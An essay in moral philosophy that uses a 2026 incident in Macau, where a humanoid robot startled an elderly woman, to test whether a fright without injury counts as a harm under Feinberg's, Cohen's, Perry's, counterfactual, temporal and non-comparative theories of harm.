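# Whether Fright Without Injury Is a Harm: Theories of Harm, Offense and Consent Applied to Robots

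## What fright without injury is, and five cases to test

On the evening of 5 March 2026, police in Macau received a call about a woman in her seventies who needed help outside a building in the Patane neighbourhood. She had been using her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her, and it startled her. According to the police statement in *Macau* (2026), by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, the robot did not touch her and she was not injured, but she felt ill, went to hospital and was later discharged. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) reports that she shouted at the robot, "You're making my heart race!" It adds that she pressed no charges and that police reminded the operator, a man in his fifties, to "avoid causing danger or alarm" to passers-by.

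Whether anyone harmed this woman is a question for moral philosophy as much as for the police. Ethics and law both let people do many things that others dislike, but far fewer that harm them. Philosophers disagree about what harm is, and most of their examples involve death, injury, illness or the loss of property. A fright with no lasting effect does not fit easily among them. Robots make the problem practical, because a machine that moves among strangers can frighten them without malfunctioning or touching anyone. Analysts cited by Lusa estimate that the world had about 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, more than 85% of them in China.

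Reports of the Macau incident differ. The Online Citizen's *Elderly woman taken to hospital after being frightened by humanoid robot* (2026) places it in late February, on another street, and describes the robot as following her. In Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*, the robot stopped behind her in a narrow pedestrian lane, and its lights alarmed her when she turned round. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026) adds that the robot could not get past her and was waiting. Being followed by a robot at night is different from finding one waiting behind you, so this report uses the police version, in which she looked round and found it there.

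The hospital stay was probably less serious than some headlines suggest. The head of the education centre that owned the robot said he went with the woman to the hospital and took her home early the next morning. Police officers led the robot away, which people online jokingly called an arrest, and Mok reports in *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* that they gave it back to its operator nearby.

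### Startle, fear, anxiety and disorder

Startle is the involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden event, and it requires no belief about danger. Suddenness is its main trigger (Åsli and Flaten 2012, *In the Blink of an Eye*). Experimenters typically use sounds that reach full volume in under ten milliseconds, and a sound with an almost instantaneous onset can startle people at only 60 decibels, roughly the level of conversation. Touch and sight can also trigger the reaction.

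The startle reflex begins in the lower brainstem. The eyes shut, the neck and trunk bend forward and the elbows flex, a posture that *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* interprets as defensive. Facial muscles react after about 14 milliseconds, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). The front of the brain needs around 500 milliseconds to process the same event. A person startled by a robot behind them therefore jumps before forming any view of it.

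The effects of a startle outlast the jump itself. Diarra and colleagues report that a startle disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and that it impairs thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. The heart speeds up, slows, then speeds up again over 20 to 60 seconds, a sequence described in *Habituation of parasympathetic-mediated heart rate responses to recurring acoustic startle* (Chen, Aksan and colleagues, 2014). If the brain finds no threat, the whole reaction fades quickly. People warned of a loud noise can still startle at it.

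Fear is an unpleasant emotion about something a person takes to be dangerous. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance* (Ohi, Fujikane and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an acute response to an immediate threat, real or perceived, with an urge to escape, sweating, trembling, palpitations and sometimes nausea. Philosophers usually distinguish fear from startle on the grounds that an emotion, unlike a reflex, includes an evaluation of its object. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, which gives this account, emotions last for seconds or minutes, and moods for much longer.

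The body may take a while to settle after real danger. *Real-time sensing of war's effects on wellbeing with smartphones and smartwatches* tracked people's heart rates when missile sirens sounded. The median rise was 15.4 beats a minute, and one participant's heart rate took about 20 minutes to return to normal. In *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, a startling noise in a laboratory caused almost the same rise, about 15 beats a minute at its peak. The match may be a coincidence, because the studies measured the rise differently and people who hear a siren may be hurrying to a shelter. Still, a racing heart is poor evidence of how much danger somebody was in, or thought they were in.

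People can stay afraid of things they judge to be safe, so "takes to be dangerous" here means that a thing strikes the person as dangerous, whether or not they believe on reflection that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon, which a visitor judges safe but still perceives, emotionally, as dangerous.

In *Startle*, Robinson (1995) rejected the line between startle and emotion, arguing that startle belongs on the spectrum of emotional responses and is a useful model for the others. But Robinson's theory is non-cognitive, so it gives no reason to think the reflex involves a judgment about danger. For the ethics of frightening people, that absence of judgment matters more than whether startle counts as an emotion. Some objections to counting distress as harm rely on the distress depending on what the person believes,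 so they don't apply to a reflex.

Anxiety is more diffuse than fear and concerns the future. Ohi and colleagues associate it with worry, avoidance and muscle tension, and with threats that may or may not arrive. Scientists disagree about how much it differs from fear. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* reports brain scans in which one overlapping circuit responded to both kinds of threat, in brief surges when the threat was certain and close and at a sustained level when it was uncertain. The distinction is therefore partly a convention, but it is useful here. If the woman in Macau had spent the following week dreading that street, she would have suffered anxiety as well as fright, and anyone assessing the robot's effects on her would have to count both.

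Lasting mental disorders are a separate category. In a specific phobia, a particular object or situation sets off intense fear, and the person goes to great lengths to avoid it. Generalised anxiety disorder involves uncontrollable worry on more days than not over six months. Post-traumatic stress disorder, which psychiatrists classify separately from the anxiety disorders, involves re-experiencing the trauma, heightened arousal and emotional numbing. Ohi and colleagues also explain that avoidance can prolong an anxiety disorder because it brings momentary relief but keeps the person from getting used to what they fear.

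A fright is a short episode of startle or fear, often startle that turns into fear, that leaves no bodily injury and no lasting mental disorder. The Macau incident, as police described it, fits this definition, though not perfectly, because the person also felt ill and spent part of the night at a hospital. A theory of harm might count those effects but give no weight to the seconds of alarm that led to them.

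### Four questions about one fright

People often treat four questions as one: whether the fright was bad for her, whether it was a harm, whether anyone wronged her, and whether the law should forbid frights like it or make somebody pay for them. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

The easiest of these claims to grant is that the fright was bad for her, at least while it lasted. She felt alarmed and unwell, which is bad for her on almost any view of what makes a life go well. Whether the fright was a harm depends on the theory. On some theories, an event is a harm if it damages something she has a stake in. On others, it is a harm if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, or if it puts her in a bad state at all.

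To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them, and that can happen without harm. A man who reads his sister's diary, puts it back and never mentions it has wronged her, even if her life goes on exactly as before. Harm can also occur without wrong, as when a baker fairly ruins an old shop by opening a better one across the road. In Macau, the operator, the education centre and conceivably the manufacturer may have wronged the woman, but the robot did not, because it owed her no duty.

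The legal question is whether to forbid the conduct and whether to compensate people for it, and a legislature can do either without the other. It also involves its own considerations, such as the cost of enforcement and, in many claims for mental injury, the severity of the effect. The law forbids some conduct even when it harms no one, such as driving carefully without a licence, and it leaves many real wrongs alone, such as breaking a promise to a friend.

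A database entry shows how easy it is to confuse the questions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in which software writes explanations of why an event qualifies. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) concerns a humanoid that behaved aggressively towards someone at a festival, with no reported injury. The entry classes this as an incident because the malfunction "directly led to a harm or injury risk to a person", and also cites the bystanders' alarm. Harm, risk of injury and alarm are three different things. The label may be sensible for a database meant to catch problems early, but it doesn't settle whether the alarmed bystanders suffered a harm.

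Two Macau legislators, Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng, made a similar jump when they responded to the incident by asking for mandatory registration, liability insurance, stricter rules for commercial promotions and on-site supervision. According to Macau Daily Times, they argued that system failures and operating errors could cause personal injury, property damage and complicated liability disputes. None of those had happened in Patane. Their case for regulation may be good, but it rests on injuries that robots might cause later, and someone could accept it while thinking the fright itself too slight to matter.

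Physical injury removes the doubt about whether a harm occurred, but leaves other questions open. RTP's *Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026) reports that a five-year-old girl in China lost four teeth when a humanoid robot struck her. Her injury is a harm under any plausible theory, yet nine months later there was still no agreement on compensation.

### Five cases

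In the Macau incident, the woman was startled, she had not chosen to be near the robot, and as far as anyone knows she was in no danger. Each of these features could affect the answers, so four more cases vary them. In the table, a bystander is someone who meets a robot without having chosen to use it or be near it.

| Case | What happens | Main reaction | Physical danger | The person's position |
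|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street case | A humanoid robot stands behind a pedestrian, who looks round and sees it | Startle, then perhaps fear | None known | Bystander |
| Following case | A delivery robot keeps pace behind a pedestrian | Fear | Little or none, but the pedestrian cannot tell | Bystander |
| Arm case | An industrial arm swings close to a worker but cannot reach them | Startle or fear | None from the arm | Employee |
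| Haunted-house case | A robot scares visitors who have paid to be scared | Startle and fear | None beyond the ordinary | Customer |
| Ladder case | A robot startles someone on a ladder | Startle | Real, from a fall | Bystander |

The street case keeps the Macau facts as the police gave them, with some details added from IBTimes UK. The robot was a Unitree G1, a Chinese model about the size of a child, 127 centimetres tall and weighing 35 kilograms. The education centre said it had shown the robot around Macau for six months, including at the city's main tourist sites, to a broadly positive response, and this was the first outing to involve the police. The robot was running partly on programmed movements and partly by remote control, supervised by staff who were nearby and could have moved it.

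The next case simplifies a real incident. *מרדף ברחובות* ("Chase in the Streets"; Shpitz, October 2026) describes a video from Moscow of an elderly woman with a shopping trolley and a delivery robot travelling behind her on a footpath. She quickened her pace and then began to run, but the robot closed to within a few metres. Nobody knew whether its navigation had failed, it had misclassified her as an obstacle or it was just following its planned route. In the simplified version, the robot only keeps pace. The pedestrian's fear builds over a minute or more and depends on how she interprets the machine, whereas the woman in the street case jumped before she had time to interpret it.

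The arm case has two versions. In one, the worker does not know the limit of the arm's reach and reasonably fears a blow. In the other, the worker knows that the arm stops short but flinches anyway, like the visitor on the platform over the Grand Canyon. In both versions, the worker is there for the whole shift, so the arm may swing past hundreds of times.

Visitors to the haunted house have paid for the kind of fright that the pedestrian in the street case objected to. Their bodies may react in much the same way, since expecting a shock does not reliably prevent a startle. If the street case is a harm and this one is not, something other than the reflex must explain the difference, perhaps the visitors' agreement or their enjoyment of the whole evening.

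In the ladder case, the robot itself may be as harmless as the one in Macau. The danger comes from the startle reflex, which bends the trunk, flexes the arms, and then upsets coordination for several seconds, just when the person needs a steady grip. Aviation researchers worry about startle for the same reason. Diarra and colleagues mention the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, in which the pilot reflexively pulled back on the controls after being startled by the onset of a stall. The person on the ladder keeps hold and climbs down unhurt. If they had fallen and broken a wrist, the case would no longer be one of fright alone.

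## Harm as a setback to interests

John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that a society may coerce its members only to prevent harm to others. If every unwelcome experience counted as a harm, the principle would allow the state to forbid almost anything. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used a definition that avoids this result by tying harm to people's interests rather than their feelings.

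### Interests, wants and setbacks

On this definition, to harm a person is to invade one of their interests. A person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it, meaning that they gain or lose depending on how it fares. The word "stake" comes from betting, where a gambler with money on a horse loses something if the horse loses, but a spectator who just likes the horse's name does not. Feinberg admitted that the definition is circular, because deciding what counts as gaining or losing already requires some idea of what an interest is. He thought it useful anyway, but the circularity makes the definition harder to apply to fright, where the dispute is largely about what counts as losing something.

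Feinberg used the term "welfare interests" for interests in things people need whatever their plans are, such as health and enough money to live on. A person can have a welfare interest without caring about it. For example, a heavy smoker who no longer worries about his lungs still has an interest in keeping them healthy. Ulterior interests come from a person's own long-range goals, such as writing a book, raising a family or building a dream house. They depend on the person wanting the goal, so they end if the person gives it up.

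But for Feinberg, wanting something, even badly, is not enough to create an interest. The want must be stable and deep-rooted, and the person must have some reasonable hope of fulfilling it and some influence over whether that happens. Few football fans have a stake in their team's winning unless they have bet on it, and a sudden desire to go to the cinema does not create a stake in seeing the film. In a footnote, he applied the same thought to disappointment. A fan whose team loses has in a sense "lost" something, but the disappointment is the whole loss. A family upset that their house has burned down has also lost the house, so only the family has been harmed.

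An event sets back an interest when it worsens the condition of the thing the person has a stake in. *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) quotes an example from Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others* (1984), in which a broken arm is a harm because the arm temporarily can't serve its owner's needs, which is separate from the pain. Feinberg also remarked that if Abel had no interest in keeping his body whole and working, Cain could have hurt or annoyed him with a punch on the nose, but not harmed him.

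*Harm* (Cohen, 2018) explains that Feinberg's harm principle counts only setbacks to interests that are also wrongs. Suppose somebody is so frail that a sneeze can knock them over. The fall sets back their interests, but the person who sneezed has not wronged them, and they can't ask the government to stop people sneezing. A fright can therefore fall outside the harm principle either because it sets back no interests or because it wrongs no one.

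### Hurt, offense and harm

Feinberg distinguished bad experiences from harms. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) sets students a passage that divides unhappy but not necessarily harmful experiences into those that hurt and those that offend. The offended states include disgust, embarrassment, boredom and "certain kinds of responsive anger and fear". They share only two features, which are that they do not hurt and that everybody dislikes them. "Offense" is therefore much broader here than in ordinary speech, and it probably covers most frights. Its exact scope is unclear, because the passage lists anxiety but Simester and von Hirsch read Feinberg as leaving it out.

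Feinberg holds that neither a hurt nor an offended state is a harm in itself, so the distinction between them matters little here. He wrote that we suffer offended states for a time and then they go, "leaving us as whole and undamaged as we were before". According to Simester and von Hirsch, harm reduces what a person can go on to do, whereas an offense need not outlast the conduct that caused it.

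On Feinberg's definition, distress still causes harm when it impairs something the person has a stake in, for instance when fear ruins someone's sleep until they fall ill, keeps them away from work, or confines them to the house. Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* similarly treats severe feelings that impair a person's liberty, such as those that harassment and threats produce, as mental harms rather than mere offense. For Feinberg, the severity and duration of distress matter only through their effect on what the person has a stake in. An hour of mild dread that makes a musician miss an audition can therefore be a harm, even though a much worse hour alone at home may not be.

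The American law professor Louis Schwartz argued that when someone exposes himself on a bus, the shock and dismay of the other passengers are in themselves a psychological harm. Simester and von Hirsch disagree. They accept that psychological harm exists, but think it requires something more than being upset, such as a loss of cognitive or evaluative powers, which most passengers do not suffer.

### The argument that a passing fright is not a harm

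Feinberg's definition yields the following argument:

1. An event harms a person only if it sets back one of their interests.
2. An event sets back an interest only if it leaves something the person has a stake in worse off.
3. A passing fright leaves the person's health, work, freedom of movement and similar goods as they were.
4. Nobody has a stake in being free from passing distress as such.
5. So a passing fright does not harm the person who has it.

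Premise 1 defines harm in terms of interests, but there are rival definitions. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) define harm in terms of needs. Roughly, to harm a living thing is to damage its body, or to put it in surroundings that damage its capacities for meeting its needs. They regard suffering as a symptom that something is wrong, not as what being badly off consists in. A fright that damages no such capacity is not a harm on their account either. They also argue that states such as shock and rage are the wrong kind of reason for coercion, partly because offense is easier to fake than harm. That worry applies less well to startle, which is a reflex rather than an attitude.

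Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "leaves" might mean that the damage has to outlast the event. It seems more reasonable to say that a setback can begin and end with the event. Abducted people, for example, cannot go anywhere while the abduction lasts, and liberty is among the things Feinberg thought people have an interest in. This makes it hard to believe a claim by the philosopher John Kleinig, which Simester and von Hirsch mention, that an abduction with no lasting effects interferes with the victim's welfare interests but does not harm them. If a setback can end with the event, the shortness of a fright is not enough to show that it is harmless.

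Premise 3 states that a fright leaves everything else as it was, which is nearly true. A startle briefly upsets coordination and thinking, and Simester and von Hirsch count that sort of loss of cognitive powers as psychological harm. Someone could argue that every startle is a tiny harm, like an arm that breaks and mends within a minute. Feinberg's best reply would be that a capacity matters because of what it lets a person do. A pedestrian who can't do mental arithmetic for a minute loses nothing by it, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation might. So the premise is true of most frights and false of some, depending on what the person was doing at the time.

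The most serious difficulty concerns premise 4, which denies that anyone has an interest in being free from passing distress. Surely everyone does, since people go to great trouble to avoid fear. If not suffering is itself an interest, any distress sets it back, even without further damage. In *Social Philosophy* (1973), which Simester and von Hirsch quote, Feinberg himself once held that all hurts and offenses are harms because everyone has an interest in not being hurt or offended, although he considered such harms too trivial to justify coercion on their own.

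Feinberg's footnote about disappointment suggests a reply to the claim that fright damages an interest in not being frightened. If a "loss" consists entirely of a bad feeling, the person has lost only the absence of that feeling, so the claim describes one experience twice. The same claim could be made about boredom, guilt or disappointment at a football result. Every unhappy experience would then be a harm, and the harm principle would no longer protect anyone's freedom to annoy other people. Simester and von Hirsch make a related objection to the supposed interest in not being wronged, which would turn every wrong into a harm without showing that it made anyone's life worse.

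A critic can answer that football is irrelevant, because welfare interests do not depend on what a person wants, and avoiding agony looks at least as good for people as having enough money. Feinberg can reply that he defined welfare interests as means. Health matters because almost everything else a person might want to do requires it. Constant fear reduces those means, but a single fright usually does not. According to Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Ronald Dworkin held a similar view of pain. He thought it frustrates people's experiential interests, but not the critical interests that determine whether their lives go better or worse overall.

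This reply is convincing about boredom but much less so about severe suffering. If a torturer put someone through an hour of extreme pain that had no after-effects, it would be very odd to say that he had not harmed his victim. Shiffrin finds it awkward that some philosophers accept that pain gives people the same kind of moral reasons as harm does, yet refuse to call it a harm. Feinberg could respond that nobody in extreme pain can think, work or go anywhere, so the hour does set back the victim's interests. But then brief incapacities count in general, and an hour of agony differs from a minute of fright only in degree. Feinberg's conclusion still holds for an ordinary fright, but because the person loses so little, not simply because fright is an experience.

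### Two revisions: Cohen and Perry

Cohen keeps Feinberg's requirement of a wrong but treats harm as an event instead of a state. A person undergoes a harm when an event wrongfully sets back their interests, whatever condition they end up in. Suppose a thief takes a dollar a day from your bank account while Warren Buffett, unknown to either of you, deposits $100 a day. After a week you are $693 better off, but the thief has still harmed you. Cohen compares this to someone who steadies herself before reaching the ground but has still fallen.

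If that is right, it no longer matters that the woman in Macau was as undamaged after the fright as before it. Cohen also thinks people clearly have an interest in not suffering pain, which Feinberg's reply rejects, and he mentions another in "mental calm". A woman who learns that someone trespassed in her home a week ago may be harmed by the news as well as by the trespass. A fright directly disturbs a person's calm, so it should also count as a setback, and as a harm if whoever caused it acted wrongfully.

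If nobody acted wrongfully, the fright is what Cohen calls a hurt. He uses the word differently from Feinberg, for whom a hurt need not set back any interest. In Cohen's example, an academic discussion may disturb a student's psychological comfort without harming the student, because nobody does wrong by holding it. His revision therefore reclassifies fright only when somebody acts wrongfully, and we cannot tell from a definition of harm when that is. It also implies that there are many tiny harms. Cohen accepts this because he thinks a harm is only one reason for interfering, which other reasons can outweigh. The law might sensibly forbid a type of conduct because its small harms would otherwise be frequent, yet not punish any particular instance.

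Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, revises Feinberg in nearly the opposite direction. Feinberg's later analysis of harming required the action to be faulty, to lack any justification or excuse, and to violate a right. Perry drops all three conditions. A broken leg is the same harm whether or not anyone was to blame, and fault can be considered later, when deciding who should pay. He also rejects Feinberg's comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. Suppose two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The owner would have lost the house even without the first fire, yet whoever started it surely harmed him. Perry therefore holds that there is no harm unless some relevant interest has become worse than it was before.

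Fright seems to pass this test, since the woman was calm before she was alarmed. But Perry treats worsening as necessary for harm, not sufficient, and he thinks only a core set of interests counts. He thinks this core probably includes health, freedom of movement and the interest in not experiencing mental or emotional distress. He says a failed attempt to injure someone could set back a core interest by causing "severe fright". He also allows that a setback may be too small to be a harm. On his account, then, a severe fright is probably a harm, but a slight one may not be.

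Shiffrin objects that choosing such a minimum reopens the question of what harm is, which we cannot answer by comparing someone's state before and after. This objection is strong in the case of fright, because everyone can agree that the woman felt worse than she had a moment earlier. They disagree only about whether she felt bad enough, for long enough, to count as harmed.

The two revisions differ most clearly over accidents. If a robot badly frightens someone and nobody is at fault, the person has probably been harmed on Perry's account but certainly not on Cohen's.

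### The street, the footpath and the arm

In the street case, Feinberg's account gives no reason to call the startle or the alarm after it a harm. The hours the woman then spent ill and in hospital are a better candidate, because she lost her usual health and the use of her time. That was a small setback to her welfare interests, caused by the fright, but it counts under the harm principle only if the operator wronged her. If he did, Cohen would also count the startle. Perry could count both the startle and the setback even if the operator was blameless, provided the fright was severe enough.

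When a robot follows a pedestrian, the fear lasts longer and, more importantly, may change where she goes. She might cross the road or give up her errand. Feinberg held that any interference with a voluntary action invades the interest in liberty, though the harm may be trivial. It is not obvious that the robot interferes, however, since it blocks nothing and only keeps pace with her. Simester and von Hirsch discuss a man who so dislikes a neighbour walking her dog on his street that he stops going out in the mornings and feels obliged to put up fences. These burdens are real, but the law should ignore them unless he is justifiably reacting to wrongful conduct. A pedestrian who cannot tell why a machine is behind her has a far better reason to react than he does, but it is doubtful whether anyone did wrong by sending the robot along the footpath.

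On Feinberg's account, whether the arm harms the worker depends on what happens to their health and work, not on whether they know it will stop short. A single swing sets back neither, so it does no harm. But if flinching slows the worker so much that they lose their job, the arm has set back their livelihood, even if they knew it would not reach them.

In a harder variant of the street case, the woman lives on the street where the robot startled her. She recovers from the fright that night and develops no disorder, but from then on she uses the back entrance and stays in after dark. Simester and von Hirsch describe a passenger who stops taking the bus because couples have sex on it, and so loses an option that matters to many people. Perry also treats a lost option as a harm. In his example, someone innocently directs a Miss America contestant to the wrong city, and she loses her chance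 to compete.

Unlike the contestant, who cannot get to the pageant, the woman can still walk down her street whenever she likes. But if her heart pounds every time she reaches the corner, going home has become harder for her than it was before. That is a loss even though the street is still open to her, just as a new toll is a loss to the people who use a road. Her case therefore differs from that of a diner who simply chooses not to return to a restaurant after one bad meal. The size of her loss depends on how much of her life took place in that street. It is negligible if avoiding the street only makes her walk to the shops slightly longer, but not if it means giving up her evenings out.

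Feinberg can therefore count the woman's loss of some of her freedom to come and go as a setback, without counting the fright itself as one. She would have lost the same freedom if a barking dog had scared her off the street. The setback must still result from a wrong. Simester and von Hirsch hold that the wrongfulness of conduct must not depend on how the other person responds to it, so her staying in now cannot show that the operator should have kept the robot off her street.

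## Harm as being worse off or badly off

Feinberg asked how a fright affects the things a person has a stake in. Many other philosophers consider only how it affects the person's well-being, and two minutes of fear make almost any life go slightly worse. The best-known theory of this kind is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not happened. *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna 2015) states the account using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Let W be a person's actual well-being, and W* their well-being in the closest possible world, the one most like ours in which the event does not happen. The event is an overall harm if W* is greater than W, and the natural measure of the harm is W* − W.

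### An hour's walk

Suppose a woman takes an hour's walk and enjoys it at a steady 5 units of well-being a minute. Nobody can measure well-being so exactly, but invented numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Undisturbed, the walk is worth 60 × 5 = 300 units. Halfway through, a robot frightens her, and for two minutes her well-being is −20 a minute. The other 58 minutes are as pleasant as before, so the hour comes to (58 × 5) − (2 × 20) = 250. She would have had 300 without the fright, so the fright is a harm of 50 units, of which 40 are fear and 10 are the pleasure she missed while afraid.

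This account sets no minimum size for a harm, so a fright that took her from 5 to 4 for a single second would be a tiny harm. Later effects also count. A night in hospital might lower her well-being far more than the fright itself did. If she instead enjoyed telling the story for years, she might be better off overall, and the fright would not be an overall harm.

The answer also depends on which event we imagine changing. If the operator in Macau had left the robot indoors, the woman there would presumably have had an ordinary evening. If the robot had stopped two metres further back, she might have turned round and jumped anyway. So taking the robot outside may have harmed her even if its exact position did not.

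In another version of the invented walk, a shop sign is loose. The robot frightens the woman, she steps back, and the sign lands where she had been standing. If she had stayed there, it would have hit her, and each of the remaining 30 minutes would have been worth −10. Her hour would have totaled (30 × 5) − (30 × 10) = −150. It actually totaled 250, so the fright benefited her overall by 400.

Those two minutes were still horrible, and philosophers call the fright a pro tanto harm, which is a harm in one respect that a benefit in another may outweigh. Hanna's example is life-saving surgery, which is good for the patient overall but harmful because it is invasive. The invasiveness is a reason to look for a gentler operation that works as well. Similarly, the woman's fear would be a reason to prefer a robot that got her out of the way by speaking to her quietly, if that had been quick enough.

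### The dog that would have barked

Suppose instead that there is no sign, but a dog is about to bark behind her when the robot startles her. Without the robot, the dog would have startled her at the same moment, and she would have been just as afraid for just as long. Her total for the hour is 250 either way, so W* − W is zero and the robot did not harm her. If the dog would have scared her more, at −30 a minute, her total without the robot would have been only 230, so the robot benefited her by 20.

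This is the preemption problem, in which one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. In a case with the same structure from Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), Jim breaks someone's arm, but if he had not, Joe would have torn it off at that very moment. Rabenberg finds it absurd to deny that the broken arm is a harm, and considers the problem fatal to the counterfactual account.

Hanna replies, following Justin Klocksiem, that such events are pro tanto harms but not overall harms. Hanna, adapting a list from the philosopher Ben Bradley, counts an event as a pro tanto harm if it is bad in itself for the person, brings about something bad in itself, or prevents something good in itself. The robot caused fear, which is bad in itself, so the event was a pro tanto harm regardless of the dog. It is also plausible that the fright was not an overall harm, because the woman would have had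 no reason to wish the robot away if she had known about the dog.

The reply works better for fright than for painless death, which is bad only because of what it takes away. For deaths, Hanna suggests adding Neil Feit's idea of plural harm, on which several events can together harm someone even if none does so alone. Plural harm also explains the 10 units of missed pleasure in the dog case. The robot and the dog together made the difference, though neither did alone, since the other would have spoilt those minutes anyway.

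However, Hanna's reply succeeds by dropping the comparison in the cases where it causes trouble. The claim that the robot brought about something bad in itself involves no comparison between the woman's state and any other. Rabenberg, who uses a counterfactual comparison even for harm in one respect, points out that the victim of the broken arm is no worse off in any respect than he would have been otherwise. Anyone who accepts Hanna's reply therefore accepts part of the rival view that harm is being in a bad state.

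Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, changed the comparison instead. According to Rabenberg, her revised account holds that something harms a person if it causes them to be in one state and, by the same means, prevents them from being in a better one. The robot made the woman afraid and thereby stopped her from being calm, so on this account it harmed her whatever the dog would have done. Rabenberg objects that the account implies that some clear benefits are harms. Suppose a dying patient with a paralysed finger can take one of two pills. One cures everything but leaves the finger slightly sore, while the other leaves the patient paraplegic with a perfect finger. On Thomson's account, a doctor who gives the first pill harms the patient, because the pill prevents the patient from having a painless finger.

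Hanna proposes a different repair for cases where people act freely. In one example Hanna discusses, a man chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered. Hanna compares what happened to the victim with what would have happened if the attacker had not tried to hurt him at all. Likewise, if an operator drives a robot up behind a pedestrian to make her scream, and would otherwise have blown a horn in her ear, we should compare her fright with being left alone. This seems right for pranks, but it doesn't solve the case of the dog, which would have barked whatever the operator intended.

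Alastair Norcross is more sceptical. He thinks that, strictly speaking, no acts really harm anyone, because an act is better for someone than some alternatives and worse than others, and the context of a conversation settles which alternative we have in mind. People discussing robot safety would compare the fright with a quiet street, but people discussing the dog might not. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the standard account against this view.

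In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg suggest that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely. They leave "adversely affect" unanalysed, and they think it was a mistake to analyse harm as a comparison. A stock market crash, for example, can damage an economy even if some other event would have damaged it as badly. The robot plainly affected the woman's well-being for the worse, so on this view it harmed her. They admit that their account may be less illuminating than its rivals, and it doesn't help measure a harm, but it gets the dog case right.

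### Compared with a moment earlier

The temporal account, also called the historical account, compares a person with how they were before. The woman went from 5 units a minute just before the fright to −20 during it. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) suggests a deliberately simple measure of such losses, multiplying their size by their duration. A drop of 25 units a minute for 2 minutes gives a loss of 50, with or without the dog.

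This matches the earlier figure only because she would otherwise have gone on enjoying herself. If rain had been about to cut her pleasure to 1 unit a minute, the counterfactual harm would have been 21 × 2 = 42, but the temporal harm would still have been 50. The temporal measure therefore includes a loss of pleasure that the rain would have caused anyway.

The simple temporal account has more trouble with people who are already badly off. Suppose the pedestrian is already frightened from walking through an unlit underpass when the robot starts following her. She is about to calm down, but the robot keeps her at −20 for another ten minutes. She is no worse off than she was just before it arrived, so on this account it does not harm her, which is hard to believe. Johansson and Risberg make the same objection using the case of a mother who drugs her sick child to stop him recovering.

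Unruh answers by separating harm from harming. Harm is the condition a person is in, and harming is whatever relation makes somebody responsible for that condition. The pedestrian is in a harmed condition because she is worse off than she was before the underpass, and the robot makes that harm worse by prolonging it. Rabenberg instead adds a rule that someone suffers a harm if they are badly off in some respect and stay that way because something prevents an improvement. Both answers give the right result here, but Unruh's leaves much to be explained by a separate theory of harming.

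Philosophers also disagree about whether becoming worse off is enough for harm. Perry thinks it is necessary but not sufficient, whereas Rabenberg thinks that every worsening in some component of well-being is a harm. Rabenberg says that making someone sad harms them by hurting their feelings, so he would presumably count two minutes of fear as a harm too. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal version of the historical view, on which an event harms people by causing them to be worse off.

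### Bad states

On non-comparative accounts, harm is being in a bad state, regardless of how the person was before or would otherwise have been. Shiffrin adopted such an account because she thought harm has moral priority, since preventing a harm often seems more urgent than providing a larger benefit. If every loss were a harm, a billionaire who mislaid a thousand dollars would be harmed, yet preventing that loss does not seem very urgent. Shiffrin therefore identifies harm with a state so foreign to a person that it causes, in words Rabenberg quotes, "a substantial clash or a severe gulf between it and one's will".

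A frightened person usually wants very much to stop being frightened, and in a startle her body moves before she can decide anything. Both seem to clash with her will. But hiccups also happen against our will, so whether a fright counts as a harm largely depends on the words "substantial" and "severe". Two minutes of terror would probably qualify, but a brief startle probably would not. The dog is irrelevant in either case, because Shiffrin holds that even if a harm would have happened anyway, that does not necessarily excuse it or make it harmless.

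Rabenberg argues that a clash with the will is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Mice can suffer harm although they probably have no wills, and someone who breaks an unconscious person's arm harms them at once. A parent who orders a child out of the mud thwarts the child's will without harming the child. Shiffrin treats damage to plants and insects as harm in an extended sense, and wants to explain the central notion that applies to individuals in moral theory. That aim is reasonable, but it makes Shiffrin's account hard to apply to fright, which animals and babies also feel. A robot that terrified a horse would surely do it some harm, whatever we think about the horse's will.

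Elizabeth Harman's version, which does not depend on the will, holds that to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease, deformity or early death. Shiffrin describes these as states worse in some respect than life with a healthy body, and objects that many harms do not affect health. Harman's list does not include fear, but if a pain that passes in two minutes is a bad state, it is difficult to see why equally unpleasant fear should not be one.

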